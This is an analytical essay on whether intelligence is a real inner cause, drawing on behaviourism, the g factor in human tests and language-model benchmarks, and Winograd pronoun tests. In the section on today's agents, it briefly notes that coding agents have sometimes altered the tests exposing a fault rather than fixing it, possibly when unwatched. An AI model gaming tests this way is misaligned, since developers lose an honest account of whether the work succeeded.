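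In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) examine a related view, which they call nomological behaviourism. It holds that the laws of nature guarantee consciousness in any robot with exactly the same dispositions to outward behaviour as a conscious being. Rachlin went further and identified consciousness with the pattern of behaviour itself, so that no law is needed to connect them. McLaughlin and Rose point out that predictions of conscious robots often rest on the weaker view, and that this matters morally because such robots would have rights. Observing that a machine behaves well doesn't establish either view. Both need a separate argument that behaviour is enough, and Block's lookup machine remains an objection to the claim that it is enough for intelligence.

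The dispute was about the words "conscious" and "human", but it also affects what Schlinger's earlier argument can prove about "intelligent". He and Rachlin agreed that no inner essence makes people behave as they do, but they still disagreed about Watson because they had different behaviour in mind. Anyone who accepts the 2003 argument can no longer say that Watson won because of the intelligence inside it, or that it lacks real intelligence because an inner ingredient is missing, since on this argument people lack that ingredient too. Enthusiasts and critics would both have to argue about what Watson can do, and under which conditions.

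### What today's agents do

AI agents come closer to Rachlin's list than Watson did. Watson produced one answer at a time, whereas an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a code editor, so that it acts, reads the result and chooses its next step. A coding agent changes a line to repair a function, repairs the function to make a test pass, and makes the test pass to finish a feature someone requested. Each step is part of a larger one, like the nail, the board and the floor in Rachlin's example. Agents also cooperate, at least in the sense that several of them can divide a job, exchange messages and check each other's work.

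Self-control is a harder case. Rachlin understood it as broad patterns of behavior prevailing over narrow ones, as when a drinker turns down a glass for the sake of a sober year. A coding agent faces a roughly similar choice when it can either repair a fault or alter the test that exposes it, and agents have done both. In Rachlin's terms, a single honest repair would not show self-control, just as a single refused drink would not show sobriety. A developer would need the record of many jobs, including those where the agent had reason to think nobody was checking.

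It is doubtful that an agent can be altruistic. An assistant that answers strangers' questions all day is helpful, but it gives up nothing to do so, and we usually call people altruistic when they give something up to help others. Most agents also don't acquire habits the way Rachlin wanted robots to, with patterns of behaviour that evolve over a lifetime. Reward training resembles this when it grades the result of a whole task and so strengthens a long sequence of actions together. But developers usually stop updating the parameters before release, and most of what an agent carries from one job to the next is written notes.

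Language models have also changed the debate over Schlinger's objection, because they can fluently answer "How are you feeling?" *Doing and Feeling* attributes this fluency to statistical exposure to words and denies that it is evidence of felt awareness. It notes that a thermostat already detects its own state, and that language models add only the ability to put such detections into good prose. Schlinger could similarly say that a chatbot has learnt the replies without having the bodily senses he thought they should describe. If statements about one's feelings are forecasts, as Rachlin holds, a researcher can test them by asking a model how it will act in some situation, putting it in that situation many times, and counting how often its forecast was right. Accurate forecasts would show that the model's self-descriptions are useful, which on Rachlin's theory is most of what we want from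 anyone's self-descriptions. Those who side with McDowell would reply that the experiment does not address whether the model feels anything.

### Solubility, patience and other dispositions

Schlinger's argument is weak at its fourth step, where the behaviour to be explained is the only evidence for the cause. Chemists call sugar soluble because it dissolves in water. If someone asks why a lump vanished in the tea, "sugar is soluble" is an informative answer, even though it sounds as empty as the one Anna's father received. It implies that the lump would have dissolved in plain water too, and that the next lump will do the same. Solubility is a disposition, a fact about what something would do in given circumstances, and citing it can be informative even if it isn't a separate thing inside the lump.

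Two things can also share a disposition without sharing a mechanism. Table salt and sugar are both soluble, but salt breaks up into charged particles, while sugar separates into whole molecules. Someone who inferred a single "solubility factor" inside both would be mistakenly making the second of the three inferences, from an ability to a single inner cause.

Rachlin's reply contains a psychological example of the same kind. Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. A common formula for the results is

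V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the sum on offer, D is the delay, V is what the delayed sum is worth to the person today, and k is a number that is higher for impatient people. Suppose Ben is indifferent between $50 today and $100 in 20 days. Then 50 = 100 / (1 + 20k), which makes his k equal to 0.05 per day. To say that Ben is indifferent because his k is 0.05 would be circular, since that choice was how we obtained the number. But the formula also says that $100 in 60 days is worth only $25 to him now, so he should accept $30 today instead. This is a prediction about a choice he hasn't made yet, and it may fail.

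Rachlin thought such functions were useful for identifying addicts, but he did not believe that the nervous system contains them, and he advised against programming them into robots. He wrote that they measure self-control but do not determine it. People also discount food differently from money, and money differently from cars, so Ben's k for money would be a poor guide to how he behaves at dinner. A disposition is informative only within a certain range, and someone has to find out what that range is.

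The same goes for Anna's 130. If it lets the psychologist predict how she will manage in a chemistry course she hasn't started, then calling her intelligent conveys more than reporting her score. In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry (2021) reports research in which test scores correlate with education, income and the complexity of people's jobs. Curry also reports that the general factor (g), the statistical summary of how scores on different tests rise and fall together, predicts job performance better than almost any other psychological measure. Such findings link the scores to things outside the tests, but they do not identify an inner cause. A comfortable home could raise both the score and the income, and Gatley argues that IQ tests reflect a good deal of social circumstance.

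How much of Schlinger's conclusion holds depends on what he allows a label to cover. If "various behaviors in their contexts" includes behaviour that hasn't happened yet, then a word for a disposition is such a label, and his view is compatible with this reply. If it covers only what someone has already done, he is mistaken, because labels for dispositions regularly support predictions. Either way, he is right that a test score is not evidence for whatever produced that score, but "myth" is too strong a word for intelligence on that basis.

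### Intelligent for whom?

Curry agrees with Ryle that intelligence is a disposition, and adds that it depends on who is judging. On his account, being intelligent in the everyday sense means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter considers worth solving. Calling someone intelligent therefore always ranks them against others, and the ranking depends on the interpreter's values.

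Curry's main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where parasites infect more than 95% of the children and families treat illness with herbs. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of these remedies and gave them conventional intelligence tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary in English, the language the children use in school. Many families there do not value formal schooling highly, and some people refuse to take on a bookish child as an apprentice. An uncle in Usenge might call a girl clever, while a visiting American teacher would call her slow. Curry holds that both can be right, because it is an objective fact that she is intelligent by the uncle's standard and also an objective fact that she is unintelligent by the teacher's.

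Although this looks like a concession to Schlinger, Curry rejects the conclusion that intelligence is a myth. Curry does accept that people invented the construct, as Sternberg holds in writing that intelligence "really is nothing in particular". But people also invented the category of weeds, and the plants in it are still real. Similarly, the girl can treat a fever whatever anyone thinks of her, and the interpreter only decides to count that ability as intelligence.

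Curry agrees with Schlinger that everyday talk of intelligence does not refer to a component in the head. He points out that researchers who study the mechanisms of thought hardly use the concept, although those who study differences between people use it constantly. He thinks that even if working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, lay behind every kind of cleverness, it would explain intelligence but would not be what the word means. This is persuasive for everyday usage, because people have ranked one another by intelligence for millennia without any theory of memory.

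Curry wrote about people, but his definition is also useful for checking claims about machines. "This model is more intelligent than a doctor" is incomplete without a set of problems, a group of doctors and someone who considers those problems the important ones. Hinton, who says language models understand, and LeCun, who has ranked AI below the house cat, may disagree partly because they value different problems, since a cat moves well through a cluttered room but can't write an essay. Curry's relativism can't explain all of their disagreement, though, because they also expect different things of future systems, and one of them will prove more nearly right whichever problems we value.

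### Doing without the word

Gatley proposes that schools stop using the concept and treat the word "intelligent" much as they already treat "stupid". She judges a concept as one might judge a medicine, by whether it does its job and what its side effects are. In schools, she finds, the concept is used to select pupils for scarce places and to identify those who need support. Its side effects are that it discourages those who score badly and makes social advantages look objective. Its historical side effects were far worse. She cites the American laws under which institutions sterilised more than 60,000 people because they had been classified as "feeble-minded", a classification that intelligence tests had helped to establish.

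Gatley considers three revisions of the concept of intelligence before recommending its removal. The first defines intelligence as an aptitude for theoretical activities, which teachers would judge by watching how pupils learn, but their prejudices could affect those judgements. The second, Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, divides the concept into several, but studies have found that most of them correlate closely with general intelligence, so the same children would count as intelligent in most categories. The third, from the philosopher Catherine Malabou, treats intelligence as a process that belongs to communities. Gatley thinks this avoids the harm but doesn't help teachers decide which pupils need support.

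Gatley would replace intelligence with competence, meaning how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. If an intelligence test predicts low grades for a student who wants to study medicine, her teacher can only advise her to lower her ambitions, but if she has done badly in a science test, they can go through her mistakes and plan what to study next. This is a real advantage, though Gatley probably overstates how much harm the change would prevent. Wealthier families can buy coaching for science exams too, and failing an exam also hurts. She acknowledges that competence measured today doesn't show how good someone may become, and answers that schools can look at related subjects. But this uses one performance to predict another, which brings back something like the concept of ability.

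Gatley explicitly makes no claim about the word outside education, and some of her reasons, such as the risk of discouraging students, don't apply to machines. The positive half of her proposal does apply. For a company choosing software to read invoices, the software's error rate on similar invoices is more useful than a judgment of its intelligence. But buyers, and especially people responsible for safety, also need to know what a system will do in situations where nobody has tried it. Even a long list of competences doesn't contain that information, so they need evidence of how well success on some tasks predicts success on others.

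### What carries over to machines

The charge of circularity also applies to machines. If a company says its new model scores higher on a reasoning benchmark because it is more intelligent, and offers the score as proof, the explanation is circular in the same way as in the example of Anna and her father. It becomes informative if the company names tasks outside the benchmark on which the model should also do better, and then tests it on them.

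Functional analysis also applies to machines, and is easier to do with them. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* describes a robot that says "hello" to whatever it sees. People respond but rats don't, so in time the robot greets only people. A behaviour analyst can call the sight of a person a discriminative stimulus, meaning a signal that the behaviour will be rewarded, and can call the person's response a reinforcer, as with a pigeon. These terms describe how the surroundings affect behaviour, so they apply even though the robot and the pigeon learn by different internal mechanisms. An experimenter with a language model can also do things Skinner never could, such as putting the same question to it a thousand times with one word changed and erasing its memory of each trial before the next. If she has access to the training data, she can also check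 what the model was exposed to before the experiment, whereas nobody can fully reconstruct a person's history.

Restricting the evidence to outward behaviour makes less sense for machines than for people. Konigsberg argues in *Beyond Behavior* that Turing's decision to judge machines by their outputs has constrained AI research for seventy years by shutting out questions about process and mechanism. That overstates the case, since some researchers do study the internal workings of neural networks, but it is a fair criticism of the many evaluations that end with a score. Schlinger's fourth step was plausible for mental testing because testers usually had only behaviour to go on. Engineers can record what the parts of a neural network do and switch some of them off. If switching off one group of units ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its French intact, they have evidence that the arithmetic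 has an internal cause distinct from the arithmetic scores.

Such evidence keeps an explanation from being circular, though it may not reveal anything worth calling the machine's intelligence. Salt and sugar turned out to dissolve by different mechanisms, and a model may likewise solve chess problems and translate text by mechanisms that have little in common. Finding a part that every task depends on would not be enough, because every task also depends on the power supply. To support the claim of a single inner cause, researchers would have to find something that many different tasks use and show that strengthening it improves the model on tasks they had not trained it for.

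## One general factor in test scores, in people and in AI models

The best-known evidence that intelligent behaviour has a single cause is statistical. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind all the scores. Psychologists call its statistical counterpart the general factor, or g. Researchers using the same methods have also found a general factor in language models' benchmark scores, and it is stronger than the one in people's test scores. Whether a general factor points to a single inner cause depends on how it is calculated and what else could produce it.

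### From correlations to a factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 when they rise together exactly along a straight line, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

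The next step is to find the weighted total of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. Suppose a researcher has k tests, rescales each so that its variance (the standard measure of how spread out the scores are) is 1, and finds that every pair correlates at r. The best weights are then equal, and the calculation has three steps:

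1. Add up the k scores. The variance of the sum is k from the tests themselves, plus k(k − 1)r from the correlations between them.
2. Divide by k, to allow for having added k scores together. This leaves 1 + (k − 1)r.
3. Divide by k again, because the k tests have a total variance of k.

The first component's share of the variance is therefore

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.82, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.82) / 5 = 0.856, or 86%, of the variance in scores. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, roughly as people's scores do, it explains 55%.

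In this example, the statement that one factor explains 86% of the variance only restates the correlation of 0.82 that went into the formula. "Explains" here means that the scores move together, not that the factor causes them. Even five tests with no correlation would give a share of 20%. Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, a related method that first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test or due to measurement error. When all the correlations are equal, the factor's share equals the correlation, so the same five tests would give 82%.

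### Thomson's many causes

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores could correlate in this way without any common cause. Imagine that the mind contains N independent elements, such as habits and scraps of knowledge, each stronger in some people than in others. Every test draws at random on a share p of them, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of the elements used. If each element has a variance of 1, the variance of a test is pN. Two tests have about p²N elements in common, and that number is also their covariance, the amount by which they vary together. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

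p²N / pN = p.

If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements and correlate at 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would explain 55% of the variance, as in the example above, but all ten tests would share only about one of the 1,000 elements. An analyst who saw only the scores could easily mistake that component for evidence of a single powerful cause.

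*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists other accounts that do without a single cause. Abilities may strengthen each other as a child develops. For instance, better reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier still. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. Nearly everyone accepts the first. Moving from the first to the second means inferring a single inner cause from an ability, and Thomson's model shows that correlations alone cannot justify that step.

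### What g predicts, and what it describes

Defenders of g have evidence beyond the correlations between tests. In Krakauer's summary, those correlations appear in many populations, and g strongly predicts educational attainment, health and job performance. Psychologists have also found that the general factors of test batteries built independently by different teams correlate above 0.95.

These findings answer two serious doubts about g. Schlinger's charge of circularity doesn't apply to a factor that predicts people's health, since nobody used health data to calculate it. And g can't be a quirk of one psychologist's choice of tests if other choices give almost the same ranking.

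But neither finding settles how many causes there are. In Thomson's model, the total scores on two separate batteries of k tests correlate at

kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

For two batteries of 20 tests and p = 0.5, that is 10 / 10.5, or 0.95. Thomson's model can also account for the predictions, because a person with many strong elements should do well in any job that draws on many of them. So g may reliably measure a disposition even if hundreds of separate elements produce it.

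The psychologists Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan argued in 2006 that g describes differences between people, not a mechanism inside any one of them. Every runner needs a heart, but if a group of runners all had equally good hearts, no analysis of their race times would reveal that hearts matter. A factor can also reflect something outside the runners, such as how much they can spend on coaching. If Anna, the girl with the IQ of 130, were the only person in the world, she could still solve puzzles, but there would be no g because she would have nobody to differ from. We can reasonably use g to predict which children will solve a puzzle, but not to explain how Anna solves it.

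### The general factor in language models

Studies of AI replace the people with models and the mental tests with benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models that had scores on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in March 2024. Many were near-copies of one another, which could inflate the correlations, so they reduced the sample to 591. Their 12 tests ranged from school arithmetic and completing everyday sentences to law, medicine and history.

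Ilić and Gignac found that every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. They suggest that part of the difference comes from the tests. A model doesn't tire, so researchers can ask it thousands of questions and get a more precise score. When they used only tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also all in text, and none measured spatial ability.

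They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as theories of human intelligence propose, but the data did not fit that structure. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. They leave open whether the general factor measures intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learnt, much as a school exam measures what a pupil has learnt. Gignac had argued earlier that there may be more evidence for achievement, since a proper test of intelligence requires novel problems. High correlations are compatible with either interpretation, because a model that has absorbed more text tends to do better at history, law and arithmetic.

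*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed a newer sample of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If so, a new model's improvement on all ten is far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence that it is more capable in general.

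Krakauer looked at how the pattern changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. Those five covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component took 90% of the variance. He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed four periods separately:

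| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks this happened because developers first took the same approach, training ever larger models on ever more text, and later began to specialise. In the last period, some models worked through long chains of reasoning before answering, which he thinks separated skill at hard mathematics and science from breadth of knowledge.

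The fall to 64% is weak evidence for this. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test. For the previous period, which had seven models, he shuffled the scores to remove any real connection between the benchmarks. About one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance would produce such a result more often with only four models. The earlier fall is better supported, since the share across all five benchmarks went from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. But by then the best models were approaching full marks on some of the older benchmarks. When all the models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, so the correlations can drop even if no model has specialised.

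### Size, release dates and training data

Models differ from people in ways that can create or exaggerate a general factor. One is that newer models are generally better than older ones. Suppose a researcher tests twenty old models, which score 20 on every test, and twenty new ones, which score 80 on every test. The tests will correlate perfectly and the first component will account for all of the variance, but the researcher will have learnt only that the new models are better than the old ones.

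Real data are less extreme, and Krakauer measured how much of the pattern comes from release dates. The share of the variance in models' scores explained by release date ranged from 47% on school arithmetic to 72% on graduate science. If release date alone connected those two benchmarks, they would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. He found an average correlation of 0.82 across benchmarks, so progress over time seems to account for much of the correlation but not all of it. When he compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance.

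Removing the trend doesn't remove the effects of shared training. Most developers train on overlapping text from the internet, and a developer that gathers more of it or filters it better will probably improve its model in many subjects at once. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and can prepare their models for all of them. Either practice would make scores correlate even if a model answered history and arithmetic questions by separate means.

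Model size may also explain the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task, from following a formal argument to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters in each model. A conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that this general factor is an illusion and is really a proxy for size.

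His own results suggest a more moderate conclusion. When he included size in the analysis, two large factors and a smaller one (41%, 36% and 14%) did replace the dominant factor. But he also converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for scores flattening out near the top. With that conversion alone, and no information about size, he got almost the same three factors. The dominant factor therefore seems to depend on how the scores are scaled at least as much as on size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people.

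Kearns also tried to predict how the best models would do on each task from their results on the other 18. Predictions based on size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 and 1.47 for two methods that used the other scores. The difference between those two methods was not statistically reliable. This is some of the best evidence for a cautious version of the first inference, from performance to a general ability, because results on some tasks helped predict results on others. But all 19 tasks were multiple-choice puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prediction would extend to running a business or repairing a car.

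Enlarging a model and training it on more text usually improves it at many tasks together, including some that nobody had in mind. In that sense, size is a common cause of the differences between models. But this doesn't establish the second inference, because a bigger model may just have room for more of Thomson's elements, such as a few thousand facts about chemistry and a better routine for long division. A bigger library similarly gives better answers on every subject without having one book that contains them all. Researchers would have to look inside the models to find out, since a single shared ability and a larger collection of elements predict the same scores.

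### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent AI is overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against what they call the linear model, which ranks people, animals and machines on one scale of intelligence. On that model, AI progresses from narrow skills to the human level and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange instead, better than any person at some tasks and worse than most people at others, with errors few humans would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AI that combines superhuman skills with serious deficits.

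Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to a definition proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list or weight them. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but a different and equally plausible set would give a very different number. A single number also discards a lot of information to the extent that different capacities correlate weakly, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe they often do. They cite Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and research on animals that excel at the tasks their way of life demands but do poorly at others.

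The figures on language models count against part of this argument. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's sample correlated at 0.73 on average. If one researcher gave all the weight to six of the twelve tests and another gave it all to the other six, their totals would correlate at about (6 × 0.73) / (1 + 5 × 0.73), or 0.94, by the formula for two batteries. The two would rank the models in almost the same order despite disagreeing completely about the weights. Gardner's theory is also weak support for the argument, given the correlations that Gatley cites against the theory.

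Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly answer that benchmarks cover a small part of what intelligence is for. They mention seeing objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues, none of which the 12 tests measured. Haznitrama and colleagues provide a little evidence for this view. They gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that involves working out the missing pattern in a grid. The models' scores barely correlated with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.09), though with so few models this figure is very uncertain.

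Models can share a strong general factor and still all have strange ability profiles by human standards. For example, three models might score 90, 94 and 98 on a law exam and 30, 40 and 50 on counting objects in photographs. The two tests correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models. But all three have an odd profile compared with a person who scores 60 in law and 99 in counting, and whether they are more intelligent than that person depends entirely on how much weight each test gets. This is Borsboom and Dolan's point applied to machines. The factor describes how models differ from each other, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel are mainly interested in how models differ from us. They are persuasive about that comparison, which is also the one people usually have in mind when they ask whether AI has reached the human level.

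How strange the models are can be measured, and it varies with the kind of task. Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with 11 people on a memory game, in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. People struggled to remember their earlier moves, but did almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The models always had such a record, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version because they failed to work out from the record which boxes were still worth opening. Adding a text description of the boxes raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Across all the tests, the conditions that were hard for people were also hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with about as much agreement as there is between one person and another. The other eight models showed no such agreement, or tended to do relatively better where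 people struggled.

*HumanVQA* (2026) compares people and models on questions about images. It includes 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models got 261 of these right, and only two were missed by nine or more models. So models often miss questions that are easy for us, but different models tend to miss different ones, which we would not expect if all questions fell on a single scale of difficulty. Every strong model also correctly answered 18 questions that at least half of the participants missed. Some of the questions that people missed may be unclear, since participants agreed with each other less on them than on the rest.

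Models seem to resemble people more closely when they reason in words. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 problems in abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. People were right 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 49% of the time, no better than guessing, on problems that at least three quarters got wrong. Across all the problems, the accuracy of people and models correlated at 0.67 after allowing for problem length. The models presumably learnt much of their reasoning from text that people wrote, so they may well have picked up some of our difficulties too.

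Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution critics against taking one absurd error as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, since an optical illusion doesn't prove that people can't see. They also caution enthusiasts against treating a high IQ test score as proof of abilities outside the test. Their advice holds up well against the evidence above. In people, such a score is informative because psychologists have spent a century checking what it correlates with. Most of that checking has not yet been done for machines, and it may need repeating as the models change.

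### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by Google researchers, tests for the errors that make AI seem strange. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, in text and pictures. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, each developed from one original question, so the researchers could see whether a model that answered one version could also answer similar ones.

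Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Weaker models' scores fell much more. Among the twelve models compared in detail, even the least reliable could succeed at least once on almost every family of related questions, but it succeeded consistently on only 19% of the families.

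For the best models, occasional independent slips could explain a drop of this size without any hidden gap in understanding. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The researchers also picked questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Comparing the two scores still helps separate performance from ability, because the stricter score comes closer to measuring ability.

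The difference grows with the length of a job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only 54% of the time. It can often recover by checking its work, but only if it can notice the error. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A factory that wants a model to count parts on a conveyor belt should therefore test it many times on pictures of those parts, even if it ranks first on every general benchmark.

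## The Winograd sentences and Larson's argument that general AI is a myth

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on short texts that each contain an ambiguous pronoun. Most adults understand these texts without noticing the ambiguity, but the programs of the time did little better than guess. In 2021 Erik Larson argued that failures of this kind occur because everyday understanding depends on a kind of inference called abduction, which nobody knows how to program. By then language models had passed Levesque's test, although its designers did not believe that the models had common sense.

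### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided inference into three kinds. A wet street, which Larson uses as an example in the interview Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, can illustrate them all:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain makes streets wet, and it is raining, so the street is wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too.
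- Induction draws a rule from cases. The street was wet after every shower last year, so rain makes streets wet. The next shower could prove the rule wrong.
- Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The street is wet, and rain would make it wet, so perhaps it has rained.

The last conclusion is only a guess. Larson notes that a fire hydrant may have broken, so a sensible observer keeps looking and corrects the hypothesis if necessary. Peirce put the pattern into a schema in 1903:

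1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This would be a fallacy as a deduction, because something other than A may have caused C. Peirce avoids this by concluding only that there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The schema doesn't explain how anyone thinks of A, because A already appears in the second line. Choosing between explanations is much easier to mechanise than thinking of them. Suppose it rains on 30 nights in 100 and a cleaning truck hoses the street on 5 others. On a wet morning, the odds favour rain by 30 to 5, a probability of 86%, and any computer can do that calculation. But if the water came from a burst pipe, and nobody had listed burst pipes as a possible explanation, the calculation can't identify the cause.

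Larson is mainly interested in how people think of explanations. William Hasselberger recounts his examples in *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (The New Atlantis, 2021). Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits before he had much data to support the idea. Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin guesses that an orangutan committed a double murder after considering a shrill voice whose language no witness can identify and a body stuffed up a chimney. Larson also follows Peirce in finding this kind of inference, called abduction, in ordinary acts such as recognising an azalea or following a conversation.

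### Larson's argument

Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), builds his case on this division. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Abduction does not reduce to deduction or induction.
3. Existing AI performs only deduction and induction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. So AI is not on a path to general intelligence.

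Deduction and induction might not be enough. A deduction only draws out what its premises already contain, so no deduction from the police reports would have introduced an orangutan. Induction projects past patterns into the future, and those patterns can break. Larson's example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects breakfast every day because breakfast has always come, but is killed on Christmas Eve.

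Larson associated deduction with the older AI programs, which followed hand-written rules, and induction with machine learning. He called machine learning systems "sophisticated counting machines". He argued that they can use only the clues in their data and give most weight to the most frequent ones. If someone posts "Get me some sunscreen!" during a blizzard, a program that counts words will advertise sunscreen when it should advertise heated socks. He also thought the deep learning models of the time were close to saturation, the point at which more data stops improving them.

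The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022) quotes Larson's claim that nobody "has the slightest clue" how to program abduction and that no one is working on it. The claim was exaggerated but had some basis. Jerry Hobbs and colleagues published *Interpretation as Abduction* in 1993, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) counts Hobbs's work among early attempts to resolve pronouns with common-sense knowledge. It adds that AI researchers largely abandoned the approach because it was so hard to develop at scale.

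Larson's conclusion is weaker than the book's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, suggests. The myth he attacks is that human-level AI is inevitable and we are already on the path to it. "I don't mean to say that it's impossible", he told Farsight, adding that nature has developed general intelligence and people should eventually be able to do the same. A review from the Independent Institute points out that he never shows that a machine couldn't perform abduction, and proposes changing "Can't" in the subtitle to "Don't". Some sympathetic readers have gone further than he did, as in Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*.

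### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Levesque named his test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Only that word has changed, so the choice must depend on it.

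Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, explain why this seemed to require common sense. A reader presumably knows that a council's fear of violence is a reason for it to refuse a permit, and that the demonstrators' fear of violence rarely would be. The example also fits Peirce's schema, because the refusal needs explaining and the reader picks the meaning of "they" that would make it a matter of course. According to Hasselberger, Larson regards parsing ambiguous language as abduction for this sort of reason. Hasselberger illustrates the point with a similar sentence about a man who left his raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet.

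The designers tried hard to rule out shortcuts. A computer would see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and would pick one of two answers. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it can be right only half the time. The designers excluded pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills can't be pregnant. They also excluded a pair about a racecar going "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Sentences that met all the conditions were hard to write, and Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, produced about three pairs an hour.

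The Winograd sentences drew on many kinds of knowledge. To work out what is too large in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", a reader has to know something about containers. In another pair, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie now acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either very hurt or very ungrateful. The designers thought that a system able to handle all this would also know much more, and would have some way to learn what it didn't know.

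But people do not rely on such knowledge alone. The linguist Andrew Kehler put Winograd's sentence in the passive, giving "the demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers now generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, so the form of the sentence is enough to override what readers know about permits.

### From 58% to above 90%

The designers ran the challenge as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Six systems entered. The organisers began with 60 related problems that lacked the matching second sentence, most of them taken from existing texts such as children's books. The best entry got 35 of the 60 right (58%). If every problem had two possible answers, guessing at random would score at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entries relied on knowledge their programmers had added to solve the published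 examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

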